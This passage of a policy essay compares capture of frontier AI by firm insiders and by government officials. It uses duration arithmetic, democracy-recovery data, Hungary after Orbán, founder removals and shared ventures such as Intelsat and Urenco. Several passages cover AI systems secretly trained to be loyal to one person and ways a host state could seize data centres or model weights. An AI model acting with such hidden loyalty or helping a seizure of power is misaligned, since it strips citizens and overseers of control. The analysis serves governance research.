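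Inspections don't belong on the list, because a firm with the power to refuse them would do so exactly when they mattered. Incident reports and urgent security repairs don't belong on it either. Emergency halts should need only one signature, for the reason given above. Lifting a safety restriction should normally need two.

Ordinary product releases can be dangerous, but they are so frequent that a veto over each one would give officials constant leverage. A published test with a fixed deadline would work better for most of them. A model that passed could be released without further consent, and one that failed would need approval from both the firm's board and an independent public panel. Poor tests would let some dangerous models through, but a panel relying on the same tests might not catch them either.

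The panel's voting rule affects how easily a president can weaken it by leaving seats empty. Tsebelis points out that when a decision needs a majority of all members, absences raise the share of those present who have to agree. If a seven-seat panel needs four votes for every decision and a president leaves three seats empty, the remaining four members must be unanimous. A single loyalist among them can then let a project through if the panel has to vote to block it, whereas a single honest member can stop the project if the panel has to vote to approve it. For the most dangerous decisions, the law should therefore require the panel's approval and count an empty seat as a refusal.

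## Which form of capture is easier to undo?

Even well-designed vetoes can fail, and the harm then depends on how long the capture lasts, which the break-even test includes in *L*. A founder who secretly steers a ministry for a year and a president who stays in power for forty years each count as one capture, but the president's capture has a larger *L*.

### The arithmetic of duration

Let *r* be the chance that a capture ends in any given year. If *r* is constant, the share of captures that last at least *t* years is (1 − r)^t, and the average capture lasts 1/r years.

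| r per year | Still in place after 4 years | After 10 years | After 30 years | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 41% | 11% | 0.1% | 5 years |
| 10% | 66% | 35% | 4% | 10 years |
| 5% | 81% | 60% | 21% | 20 years |
| 2% | 92% | 82% | 55% | 50 years |

Suppose both forms of capture do equal harm per year, but *r* is 10% for insider capture and 2% for official capture. Official capture then lasts five times as long on average, so it is five times as harmful. In the starting case of the break-even test, a check was worth having only if official capture was less than twice as harmful as insider capture. The check would therefore fail the test. If we counted only the first 30 years, the ratio would be about 2.4 and the check would still fail, though more narrowly. If the two rates were swapped, it would pass easily.

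Recoveries can also fail. If half of them end in a new capture that lasts as long as the first, the average total time under capture doubles.

### Elections for officials, none for founders

The usual argument for fearing founders more is that officials are replaced more often. An American president can win only two elections. Mark Zuckerberg, who controls most of Meta's votes, has run the company since 2004, and four people have been president in that time. Elections concentrate the risk of removal on particular dates, so with a vote every four years, an *r* of 10% a year equals about a 34% chance of losing each election.

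This argument assumes that elections still work, but official capture threatens them. Even if an election replaces the leader, the capture may continue, because the new leader can keep the powers he inherits. *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr, 2025) gives the example of Hakainde Hichilema, whose predecessor as president of Zambia had imprisoned him on false treason charges. After winning the 2021 election, Hichilema decriminalised criticism of the president, but his government later stopped opposition parties from organising and passed an intrusive cybercrime law.

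A strong reply from those who fear officials more is that a founder lives under a state, whose police can arrest him and whose courts can take away his shares. No higher authority has such power over a government that controls its own courts and army.

But the reply works only while the state is independent of the founder. If his AI already advises the ministries and runs the army, he has captured the state as well, and no higher authority is left to remove him either. How easily a capture can be undone may therefore depend more on how far it has spread than on who started it.

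To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 90% of insider captures stay inside the firm, where *r* is 20%, and the other 10% spread to the state, where *r* is 2%. Insider capture then lasts 9.5 years on average (90% of 5 plus 10% of 50), and more than half of that average comes from the 10% that spread. If *r* is 5% for official capture, it lasts 20 years on average, about twice as long. But if 30% of insider captures spread, their average rises to 18.5 years, almost as long as official capture.

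### How often do countries recover?

Political scientists at the V-Dem Institute call a significant decline in a country's democracy *autocratization*. They call it a *U-turn* when a recovery soon follows the decline and is linked to it. Marina Nord and her colleagues there counted 198 episodes of autocratization between 1900 and 2023, and 102 of them, about half, became U-turns. According to V-Dem, most of these countries returned to roughly their earlier level of democracy.

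Bianchi and colleagues are much more pessimistic. They examined countries that went from democracy to autocracy and back, and found that nearly 90% of the turnarounds since 1994 did not last five years. Only those in Mali and Malawi lasted that long, and both countries stopped being democracies in the sixth year. About four-fifths of turnarounds before 1994 had lasted.

Both findings can be true, because one measures whether a country's democracy recovers and the other whether the recovery lasts. Suppose a country's score on V-Dem's scale from 0 to 1 falls from 0.70 to 0.45, returns to 0.70 and then slips to 0.64 three years later. The country has made a U-turn, but it fails the five-year test, which allows a drop of no more than 0.05. Its score is still above 0.5, the cut-off for a democracy, so "not sustained" doesn't always mean that autocracy returned.

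The two counts also cover different countries. Many of the 102 U-turns happened in places that were never democracies. In an earlier version of the list, 36 of the 68 U-turns began and ended below the cut-off for democracy. Of the episodes that began in a democracy, V-Dem counts 46% as U-turns since 1900 and 42% over the last 30 years.

The 90% figure is based on few cases. There were 21 turnarounds after 1994, and five ended in 2022, the last year of the data, too recently to know whether they would last. Of the other 16, 14 (88%) failed. The finding still holds, but two or three different outcomes would have changed the rate noticeably.

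V-Dem's evidence on timing is probably the most important for AI. Successful reversals usually came within about five years, or roughly one electoral cycle. No democracy that broke down had returned to its former level after more than a decade of decline, with the possible exception of Bolivia.

A constant *r* can't produce that pattern, but a mix of captures with different values of *r* can. Suppose *r* is 20% for half of all captures and 2% for the other half. In the first year, the average chance that a capture ends is 11%. After ten years, most of the 20% group have ended, about 88% of the surviving captures are from the 2% group, and the average chance has fallen to roughly 4%. Rulers may also entrench themselves over time, which would make the decline steeper. In either case, help is worth far more in the first few years than later.

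### Hungary since April 2026

Hungary is now the most important test of the ten-year pattern. Viktor Orbán returned to power in 2010, won three more elections and governed for 16 years before losing to Péter Magyar on 12 April 2026. Social Europe's *Orbán Is Gone, but His State Machine Remains* (2026) describes Magyar as a former insider of Orbán's party, Fidesz.

The size of Magyar's victory mattered almost as much as the victory itself, because his party, Tisza, won more than two-thirds of the seats, enough to change the constitution and the laws that Orbán had protected with two-thirds requirements. Without that majority, Tisza could have faced the same problems as Donald Tusk's coalition in Poland. Tusk's coalition won the 2023 election, but the president and the Constitutional Tribunal, both holdovers from the previous government, obstructed its reforms. In 2025 another candidate backed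 by the former ruling party won the presidency.

Magyar's government moved quickly. In July, a constitutional amendment ended the term of President Tamás Sulyok, an Orbán ally who signed it himself (ABC News, *Hungary's president signs a constitutional amendment ending his term*, 2026). Gizińska, in *Magyar's first 100 days in office*, lists the other main changes. A new age limit of 70 and shorter terms removed four of the 15 Constitutional Court judges. Parliament now needs a two-thirds majority on fewer subjects, and a council full of Fidesz appointees lost its veto over the budget. The prosecutor general resigned under pressure. An earlier amendment limits prime ministers to eight years in total, which bars Orbán from returning to the post and will also bind Magyar.

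#### The foundations and the missing money

Orbán's government had moved public assets worth €5–9 billion into foundations, according to DW's *Hungary* (2026). Parliament voted in June to abolish the system. The 16 foundations that did not run universities closed over the summer, and the government says this returned at least 1,284 billion forints, about €3.5 billion, to direct state control (ma.hu's *1 billió 284 milliárd forintnyi közvagyon kerül vissza az államhoz* (2026)). Ministries then divided the assets among themselves. PCH24's *Węgry* (2026) predicts lawsuits over the takeover, so some of this may still change.

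The rest will be harder to recover. In late July, parliament voted 143 to 47 to create an asset recovery office. Its head, Anna Unger, estimates the stolen public wealth at 20–60 trillion forints, or roughly €54–163 billion (Budai, 2026, *Unger Anna szerint 20–60 ezer milliárd forint lehet az ellopott közvagyon*). The foundations' assets equal only 2–6% of that, and some of those assets may not have been stolen. Because her range is so wide, Unger is setting up a separate team to measure the loss.

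Euronews' *'Nobody is immune' warns Hungary's asset recovery boss* (2026) reported on 4 December that investigators had dug up more than €20 million of the money in a forest, a tiny part of even the lowest estimate. They were also pursuing Orbán's brother, though an investigation does not establish guilt. Bede (2026), in *Nehezen, lassan, keveset, külföldi segítséggel*, finds that no country has ever fully recovered what a corrupt regime took, because the thieves had spent some of it and hidden some abroad. The best results came from quick work on individual cases with help from a powerful foreign country.

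The same difference between assets that stay put and assets that don't would probably apply to an AI firm. A new government could quickly take back shares and board seats, but it could not recover copies of a model that the old government's friends had taken, or erase what they had used it to learn about their opponents.

#### What remains of Orbán's system

Several of Orbán's appointees were still in office in October. *Magyar Péter továbbra is le akarja váltani az Orbán-rendszer idején kinevezett közjogi* (Molnár, 2026) names the heads of the supreme court, the office that administers the courts, the competition authority and the State Audit Office, which penalised an opposition party before the 2018 election. Orbán's 2011 constitution and an electoral system that favours the largest party also remain in force, though the government plans to replace the constitution.

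Parliament also still chooses constitutional judges as before. In September, Tisza's majority elected five new judges to nine-year terms, all its own nominees, while Fidesz refused to vote. Alfahir's *Új kormány, új élet?* (2026), an opinion piece, complains that Hungary seems to be changing only the nameplates. That is harsh after five months, and the new judges may be excellent, but Orbán also filled the court with his own candidates.

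Bianchi and her colleagues describe a dilemma in which following every rule gives holdovers time to obstruct reformers, but breaking rules to move faster weakens the law for the next government as well. Magyar has kept to the letter of the constitution by amending it, but critics whom Gizińska cites fear that ending a president's term this way sets a precedent for future majorities. András Baka, Tisza's nominee to replace Sulyok, has experienced an early removal himself, since Orbán's government cut short his term as head of the supreme court in 2011.

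The asset recovery office raises a similar worry. It can examine bank accounts before any criminal case begins, according to Xinhua's *Hungarian parliament approves legislation on creation of national asset recovery office* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *Hungary's Parliament Adds Safeguards to Asset Recovery Office* (2026) notes that legislators added protections. Even so, a later leader could inherit the office and its powers. Center for American Progress' *Hungary After Orbán* already questions two other enforcement actions, a raid on a Fidesz data centre and the arrest of a conservative influencer on a terrorism charge that was later dropped. Investigators may have had good reasons in both cases but explained them badly.

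Hungary shows that voters can end official capture even after 16 years, which should make people less confident that *r* falls to almost nothing after ten years. But Hungary is one case, and ending capture there took an unusually large majority. The European Union also helped by withholding about €16 billion until Hungary passed reforms. Nobody can apply the five-year test before 2031.

### Founders who left and founders who stayed

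No company founder has captured a modern rich state, so there is no equivalent of the U-turn data for insiders. The closest evidence is about whether anyone can remove a founder who behaves badly in ordinary business.

Uber's investors were able to force out Travis Kalanick, its co-founder and chief executive. In March 2017, the *New York Times* revealed that the company had used a program called Greyball to identify officials who were investigating its drivers and show them cars that didn't exist. A former engineer had described sexual harassment at the company a few weeks earlier. In June, five investors with about 40% of the votes demanded that Kalanick resign, and he did so within a day.

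Removing Kalanick's power took much longer than removing him from his job. He kept his seat on the board and the right to fill two more, and in September he used that right without warning the other directors. Benchmark, an investor, had already sued to take that right away. The dispute ended in January 2018, when the Japanese company SoftBank completed a large investment in Uber and Uber abolished shares with extra votes.

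Adam Neumann held a majority of the votes at the office company WeWork, but he also lost control. In September 2019 the company failed to sell its shares to the public and was running out of money. Neumann resigned as chief executive and gave up his majority because the company needed cash that only others could provide.

Zuckerberg has never been in that position, because Meta makes large profits. In 2019, about two-thirds of the votes from outside investors supported a proposal for an independent chairman, but it failed because he voted against it. A lawsuit did stop him from extending his control, though it didn't reduce the control he already had. In 2016, Facebook (now Meta) planned to issue non-voting shares so that he could give away much of his stake and keep control. Shareholders sued in Delaware, and the company dropped the plan in September 2017, days before he was due to testify.

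The state can take control away from a founder who holds nearly all the votes. Elizabeth Holmes held more than 99% of the votes at Theranos, a company that sold unreliable blood tests, so the other shareholders could not outvote her. In March 2018 she settled a fraud case with the US securities regulator. The settlement required her to give up voting control and barred her from leading a listed company for ten years. She stepped down as chief executive that June, when prosecutors charged her, and later went to prison.

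These examples are famous partly because they were dramatic, so they don't show how often founders lose power. They do suggest that investors can remove a founder who needs their money, and that the state can remove even one who doesn't. Frontier AI firms still raise enormous sums, which gives their investors some of the leverage that Uber's investors had. But investors have to want to use that leverage against a firm's leader, and at OpenAI in 2023 they used it to bring the chief executive back. They would also have less leverage over a firm that became as profitable as Meta.

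Theranos is better evidence for the reply to the rotation argument, but the regulator was quite lucky. A journalist, helped by former employees, had exposed the company more than two years earlier, and Holmes had no way to pressure the judges or prosecutors.

### Would advanced AI make capture permanent?

Almost every ending described here depended on people who stopped cooperating. Magyar left Orbán's circle before defeating him, and former employees exposed Theranos. South Korean soldiers moved too slowly to save President Yoon's martial law. AI systems that obeyed one leader unconditionally would not stop cooperating, so the historical rates probably overstate *r* for any capture that relies on such systems.

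If AI ran the police and the army, official capture would become harder to undo, and the effect would be greater than for insider capture. V-Dem finds that countries sliding into autocracy mostly reverse course through independent courts, fair elections, united oppositions and mass protest. All of these work from inside the country and need people to carry them through, so with AI-run forces most of them could fail at once.

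A founder with loyal AI would also be harder to remove, because he would need fewer engineers and perhaps less of other people's money. But the state could still intervene, since police can enter a data centre or cut its power whether or not anyone inside objects. Advanced AI should therefore prolong official capture more at first. It would prolong insider capture mainly by making it more likely to spread to the state.

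Suppose that, in the earlier invented case, AI cuts *r* for official capture from 5% to 1%, which raises the average length from 20 years to 100. For insider capture, *r* falls from 20% to 15% inside the firm and from 2% to 1% once the capture reaches the state, while the share of insider captures that spread to the state rises from 10% to 30%. The average insider capture then lasts about 35 years, up from 9.5. Official capture would last almost three times as long as insider capture, up from about twice as long. But if 60% of insider captures spread, they would average 63 years, and the ratio would drop to 1.6. The ratio therefore depends heavily on whether the state notices insider capture in time, which is a reason to have inspectors.

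AI could also make some captures easier to undo. Six months after the election, Magyar was still trying to replace the heads of four institutions, whose terms were set by law and who could refuse to leave. AI systems have no such rights, so a new government with lawful control of them could within days replace every model that had openly served the old leader.

Compromised models could be replaced only if someone knew which ones they were. If a founder had secretly trained a model to be loyal to him, that loyalty could survive his arrest, and the new chief executive might unknowingly go on selling the model for years. Investigators would also have to check every later model that the compromised one had helped to build. Open capture by officials might therefore be easier to undo than hidden capture by insiders after a proper handover of power, though getting to that handover would be harder.

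Legislators can influence *r* in advance. The most useful step is probably to keep people in the few jobs that end captures, such as counting votes, guarding parliament and carrying out court orders. Automating those jobs would save very little money. The law could also ensure that courts and the legislature can shut down any AI system that the police or the army uses, without needing help from the president or the supplier.

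## Would shared control by several governments prevent capture by one?

A leader who takes over a country can in time take over its courts, legislature and inspectors. If several governments ran or supervised frontier AI together, a president who turned authoritarian would need the consent of governments that answer to other voters.

### The arithmetic of five governments

Suppose five governments have one vote each, decisions need a simple majority, and each government has an independent 10% chance of turning authoritarian within a decade. Authoritarian governments would hold a majority only if at least three turned. The chance of exactly three is 0.81% (ten possible trios, each with a chance of 0.1³ × 0.9²), and the chance of four or five adds about 0.05 percentage points, for a total of roughly 0.9%.

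Most of that protection comes from giving each government an equal vote. If one government holds 60% of the votes and the others hold 10% each, the largest member can capture the firm alone, and the risk is back at 10%. A two-thirds rule would force it to find at least one partner, which would lower the risk to 3.4%.

The weakest assumption is that each government's risk of turning is independent of the others'. V-Dem's latest report finds democracy declining in the United States, Italy and the United Kingdom at the same time. Populist movements copy one another, a recession or war can hit every member at once, and a powerful government can interfere in its allies' politics. Suppose each government has a 30% chance of turning in one decade out of five, the same decade for all of them, and a 5% chance in the other four. Each government's average risk is still 10% per decade, but the chance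 that they all turn in the same decade is higher than if their risks were independent.

| Voting rule | Chance of a captured majority, if independent | With waves |
|---|---|---|
| One government decides alone | 10% | 10% |
| Five equal votes, simple majority | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Five equal votes, unanimity | 0.001% | 0.05% |
| One member with 60%, simple majority | 10% | 10% |
| One member with 60%, two-thirds majority | 3.4% | 5.3% |

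These figures assume that authoritarian governments always cooperate, which probably overstates the danger somewhat.

Unanimity looks best in the table, but there is a 41% chance that at least one of five independent governments turns bad, and that government could then block everything, including its own expulsion. The European Union has had this problem. It can suspend a member's voting rights only after all the other members agree that the country has seriously and persistently breached the union's values. The governments of Hungary and Poland promised to protect each other from this, so two of the 28 members were enough to make the threat empty. Withholding money, which did not need unanimity, worked better.

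### Intelsat: one member with most of the votes

Intelsat, the consortium that built the first global network of communications satellites, resembled the 60% case. Governments set it up in 1964 and allotted votes by each member's investment, which they based on expected use. The United States started with about 60% of the votes, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), and a cap on the total share of later members kept the US share above half.

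The treaty, printed in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), gave the other members some protection. On fourteen listed matters, such as the type of satellite, budgets and launches, a proposal's supporters needed 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member's vote, so the Americans needed some European support. For a few of these matters, the margin fell to 8.5 points after 60 days of deadlock. That was the combined vote of Canada, Japan and Australia, so Europe could delay these decisions but not prevent them if all three sided with the Americans. The Americans also couldn't hold a valid meeting alone, because a quorum required 8.5 points beyond the largest vote.

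Acting alone, the US government could still block any decision, and it could pass ordinary ones at any valid meeting. It also had powers that no vote affected, because an American company, COMSAT, managed the whole system and the US government controlled the rockets.

The Europeans accepted these terms partly because the agreement was temporary. The members aimed to replace it by January 1970, but its terms stayed in force until a new agreement took effect in February 1973. The delay suited the Americans, who had wanted to prolong the interim period. The new agreement capped the American vote at 40% and took management away from COMSAT. But a commanding lead in AI might give a country the means to ignore its partners when the time came to renegotiate, which a satellite network never gave the United States.

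### Urenco: three governments with a veto each

Urenco enriches uranium for nuclear power stations. The British and Dutch governments own a third each, and two German utilities, E.ON and RWE, share the rest (Urenco's *GRI Index 2025*). A committee with one representative each from Britain, the Netherlands and Germany oversees the company and takes all its decisions unanimously. Under a 1970 treaty, each government can therefore block exports of equipment and know-how beyond the three countries, the choice of sites for major plants and changes to the company's ownership (the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process*, 1971). The committee can also give the company binding orders, but only if all three governments agree.

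The founders also divided the physical business among their countries. A British minister told parliament that the company running the plants would be headquartered in Britain and the company building them in Germany, with the first plants at Capenhurst in England and Almelo in the Netherlands (Hansard (1969)). By 2025 Urenco had four plants in four countries, including the United States, according to S&P Global Ratings' *Standard and Poor TearSheet June 2026* (2026).

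One government can still leave on a year's notice, though its promises on safeguards and secrecy continue until the partners replace them. It could also physically take over the plant on its own soil. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (2026) reports a milder version of this problem. The treaty bans Urenco from making weapons-grade uranium for nuclear explosives, but submarine reactor fuel isn't an explosive, so the ban may not cover every military use. An open request from a democratic government is not capture, but an authoritarian British government would start with the same plant, workforce and exit clause.

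Sharing also meant that one partner's secrets could leak from another partner's country. In the 1970s the engineer A. Q. Khan worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of Urenco's Dutch partner, where he translated German centrifuge designs that the partners had shared. He took what he learned to Pakistan and used it in the country's nuclear weapons programme.

### Airbus: governments that gave up power

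Airbus's parent company, then called EADS, began in 2000 with a pact among its main shareholders. The French state and the French company Lagardère formed one side, the German carmaker Daimler the other, and the Spanish state had a smaller role. The French and German sides had equal weight and chose directors. Until 2007 the company had two chairmen and two chief executives, one French and one German in each role. The governments could stop large deals. By most accounts, German opposition ended a planned merger with the British arms maker BAE Systems in October 2012, although the German government did not vote any shares of its own.

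The partners ended the pact in 2013. France and Germany now own roughly 11% each and Spain about 4%, and together they may not hold more than 28%. They gave up the right to name directors and to veto the company's ordinary decisions. France and Germany each kept special rights over sensitive defence businesses, including a say in who sits on the boards that supervise them. One government acting alone can still protect its military secrets, and it remains an important customer and regulator. But it can't use its shares to run Airbus.

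It is encouraging that governments sometimes give up broad control in exchange for a narrow veto, as France and Germany did with Airbus. But Airbus was struggling with political interference, and neither government could dominate the other. No leading partner in Intelsat, Urenco or Airbus tried to use the venture against its own country's democracy, so the ventures' survival is weak evidence about what would happen if one did.

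### A temporary coalition of democracies

Forethought's case for sharing control of AI, published in January 2026, starts from the extreme possibility that the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) becomes, in effect, a world government. This might happen if AI research speeds up enough for the project to pull far ahead. Forethought argues that avoiding autocracy inside the project would then matter more than almost anything else, and that partner governments could oppose a member that became authoritarian.

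Forethought prefers a coalition of democracies to a project open to every state, partly because it is more feasible. In a survey of 24 countries, 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join. Votes should be weighted, because one vote per country would give citizens of small states enormous influence and the United States would refuse it. The weights should also be fixed, because if they followed population, a country could gain power by creating huge numbers of digital citizens. The arrangement should expire, since people will probably design a better one later with AI's help.

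Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns this into a draft treaty. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The United States would have 52% of the votes, the other founders would share 15%, and the rest would be for later members. A simple majority would settle most questions. Major decisions, such as what values to train into the AI and when to deploy it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the support of six of the nine founders.

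The protection therefore depends almost entirely on what counts as a major decision. An American president can make ordinary decisions alone, so for those the risk in the five-government example is the full 10%. For major decisions, the United States and at least five other founders would all have to turn. With the earlier numbers, the chance of that is under 0.01% if they turn independently and about 0.3% with waves. The list of major decisions includes deployment but doesn't clearly include internal use, and exclusive access to an undeployed model might be all a president needs.

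The weighting has two other weak points. First, companies could buy shares but not vote them. If they bought all of the 23% on offer to newcomers, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, slightly more than two-thirds, and only the six-founder rule would restrain it. Second, enforcing the treaty is a major decision, and the other members can never have more than 48% of the total, so they could not vote to enforce it against the United States. As with Intelsat, the draft also sets a deadline for permanent arrangements (five years after AGI, or 2045 if that comes sooner) but no consequence for missing it.

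Forethought calls the notes work in progress and only tentatively favours an international project. Its doubts include bureaucracy and the danger of concentrating power in one place, which applies to any single project, whoever runs it.

### An allied partnership led by Washington

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a plan closer to what an American government might accept. The United States, its allies and the leading companies would pay for and build frontier models together, on the pattern of the F-35 fighter jet program. Belfield expects Washington to make the decisions after informing and consulting the allies, who could object or leave. He ranks the partnership above both private companies and a purely national project at resisting misuse, but below both on feasibility.

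In the arithmetic above, this is one government deciding alone. Belfield expects less misuse because a president couldn't easily keep a plot secret. Allies would want evidence before a large training run, investors would want clear terms, and several parliaments would debate the cost. This scrutiny is an advantage over a secret national project and would help most against the early steps of capture, when publicity can still stop a leader.

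The right to leave is a weaker safeguard, because an ally that leaves an AI partnership can withhold future money, engineers and chips but can't take back what it has already contributed. Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the Manhattan Project, and after the war the Americans denied them access to the bomb. Belfield thinks allies could threaten to build a rival project with Dutch and East Asian chip technology. He admits this is very much a second-best option, partly because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on American protection.

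### Is there enough time?

Bostrom doubts that governments could set up such a project quickly enough, which is one reason he prefers private firms with shareholders around the world. A treaty takes time to negotiate, and the project would need enormous public funding and an untried kind of organisation. It might also develop AI more slowly than a company would. It would struggle to keep its models secret, because its staff would come from many countries and some might have diplomatic protection. It also wouldn't stop others from building AGI, just as Intelsat didn't stop the Soviet Union from setting up a rival or several countries from launching their own satellites.

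Intelsat is also the best evidence that governments could set up shared control quickly. Its founders signed the interim agreement two years after Congress committed the United States to a global system, and the first satellite went up eight months later. But the Americans had a large technical lead, and the Europeans had concluded that they couldn't build a competing system. Forethought accepts that allies have more leverage over AI, which could make negotiations slower. If AGI were three years away, even Intelsat's pace would leave very little time to build anything.

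Citizens should perhaps find Bostrom's objection about secrecy less persuasive than their government does, because the foreign staff who make a project harder to secure also make it harder for one leader to misuse unnoticed. Still, Khan's case shows that the security risk is real, and a stolen model could help someone else seize power.

### The host can seize the data centres

Every AI project faces a host-state problem because its computers and staff must be in some country, and that country's police can enter the building whatever the treaty says. Belfield would put the computing clusters in the United States and have American security agencies guard them, so the government most likely to seize the project would also be guarding it.

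The simplest remedy is to split the computing sites among countries. Forethought proposes keeping half of the computing power in the United States and spreading the rest among the other founding members. Belfield warns that splitting lowers efficiency, raises costs, weakens information security and makes secret training runs harder to rule out. He estimates that a frontier training run in 2030 could require hundreds of billions of dollars. In a hypothetical but plausible case, splitting the sites would add 10% to the cost of a $300 billion project, or $30 billion.

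Splitting the hardware across sites could even make capture easier. If each of five sites held a complete working model, a hostile government would need to seize only one, and there is a 41% chance that at least one of the five hosts turns hostile. Splitting the hardware therefore makes sense only if no host can use the model alone.

Shared custody of the weights is meant to prevent capture by one government. Cryptographers can divide a digital key into nine pieces so that any six will unlock a file but five will not. If each of nine founding members independently has a 10% chance of misusing its piece, the chance that six or more do so is below 0.01%. However, shared custody causes delay whenever the members need to unlock a model, and there is a 0.8% chance that at least four members misuse their pieces and can keep the others locked out.

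A larger limitation is that a model normally has to be unlocked to run, so an American data centre using it holds a working copy. Specialised chips can keep that copy encrypted in memory, but a government that owns the building and can take the machines apart is well placed to extract it. Shared custody therefore protects stored models much better than the one in daily use. Forethought proposes shared custody only "if technically feasible".

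Remote kill switches would let members shut down the model in use. Forethought proposes giving the leaders of all the founding countries access to them. If any leader could use the switch alone, there would be a 61% chance that at least one of the nine turned against the others and could threaten to shut the project down. Bostrom describes a better version, in which data centres keep running only while enough countries send signed approvals. A host that seized the building would have to defeat the mechanism before the approvals ran out. The members would need to pay for new chip designs, which Belfield expects to take time. They would also have to accept that a hacker or a diplomatic quarrel might switch off services that hospitals and businesses use.

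A host government can seize the machines and order its own citizens to keep working, and strict security rules may allow only those citizens into the building. Admitting vetted foreign engineers would provide witnesses to a seizure, but one of them might be a spy, as Klaus Fuchs, a British citizen, was on the Manhattan Project.

Together these measures would probably make a seizure slower and harder but not prevent it. The partners could also retaliate by withholding chipmaking equipment, which would hurt a host that still needed new chips. Forethought notes that American dependence on allies could end once the United States owns enough chips to develop AGI. A leader who expected a decisive advantage within months might also accept the retaliation.

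The partners must also be willing to intervene. They would have little selfish reason to do so if a president kept every promise to them but used the AI against opponents at home. The draft treaty includes a promise not to use AI for domestic persecution, but Washington could block its enforcement, so the partners' main recourse would be the kill switches.

The current US government seems unlikely to accept much of this. In June it ordered Anthropic to keep two models from all foreigners, including the company's own foreign employees, so it would hardly give eight other countries keys to a better one. A smaller request would be for an American firm to send encrypted copies of its access logs to two or three allied governments, which could open them only with a judge's approval. The allies would gain no power to run the firm or stop a seizure, but a president who wanted to erase the evidence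 would have to persuade allied officials, whom he couldn't dismiss.
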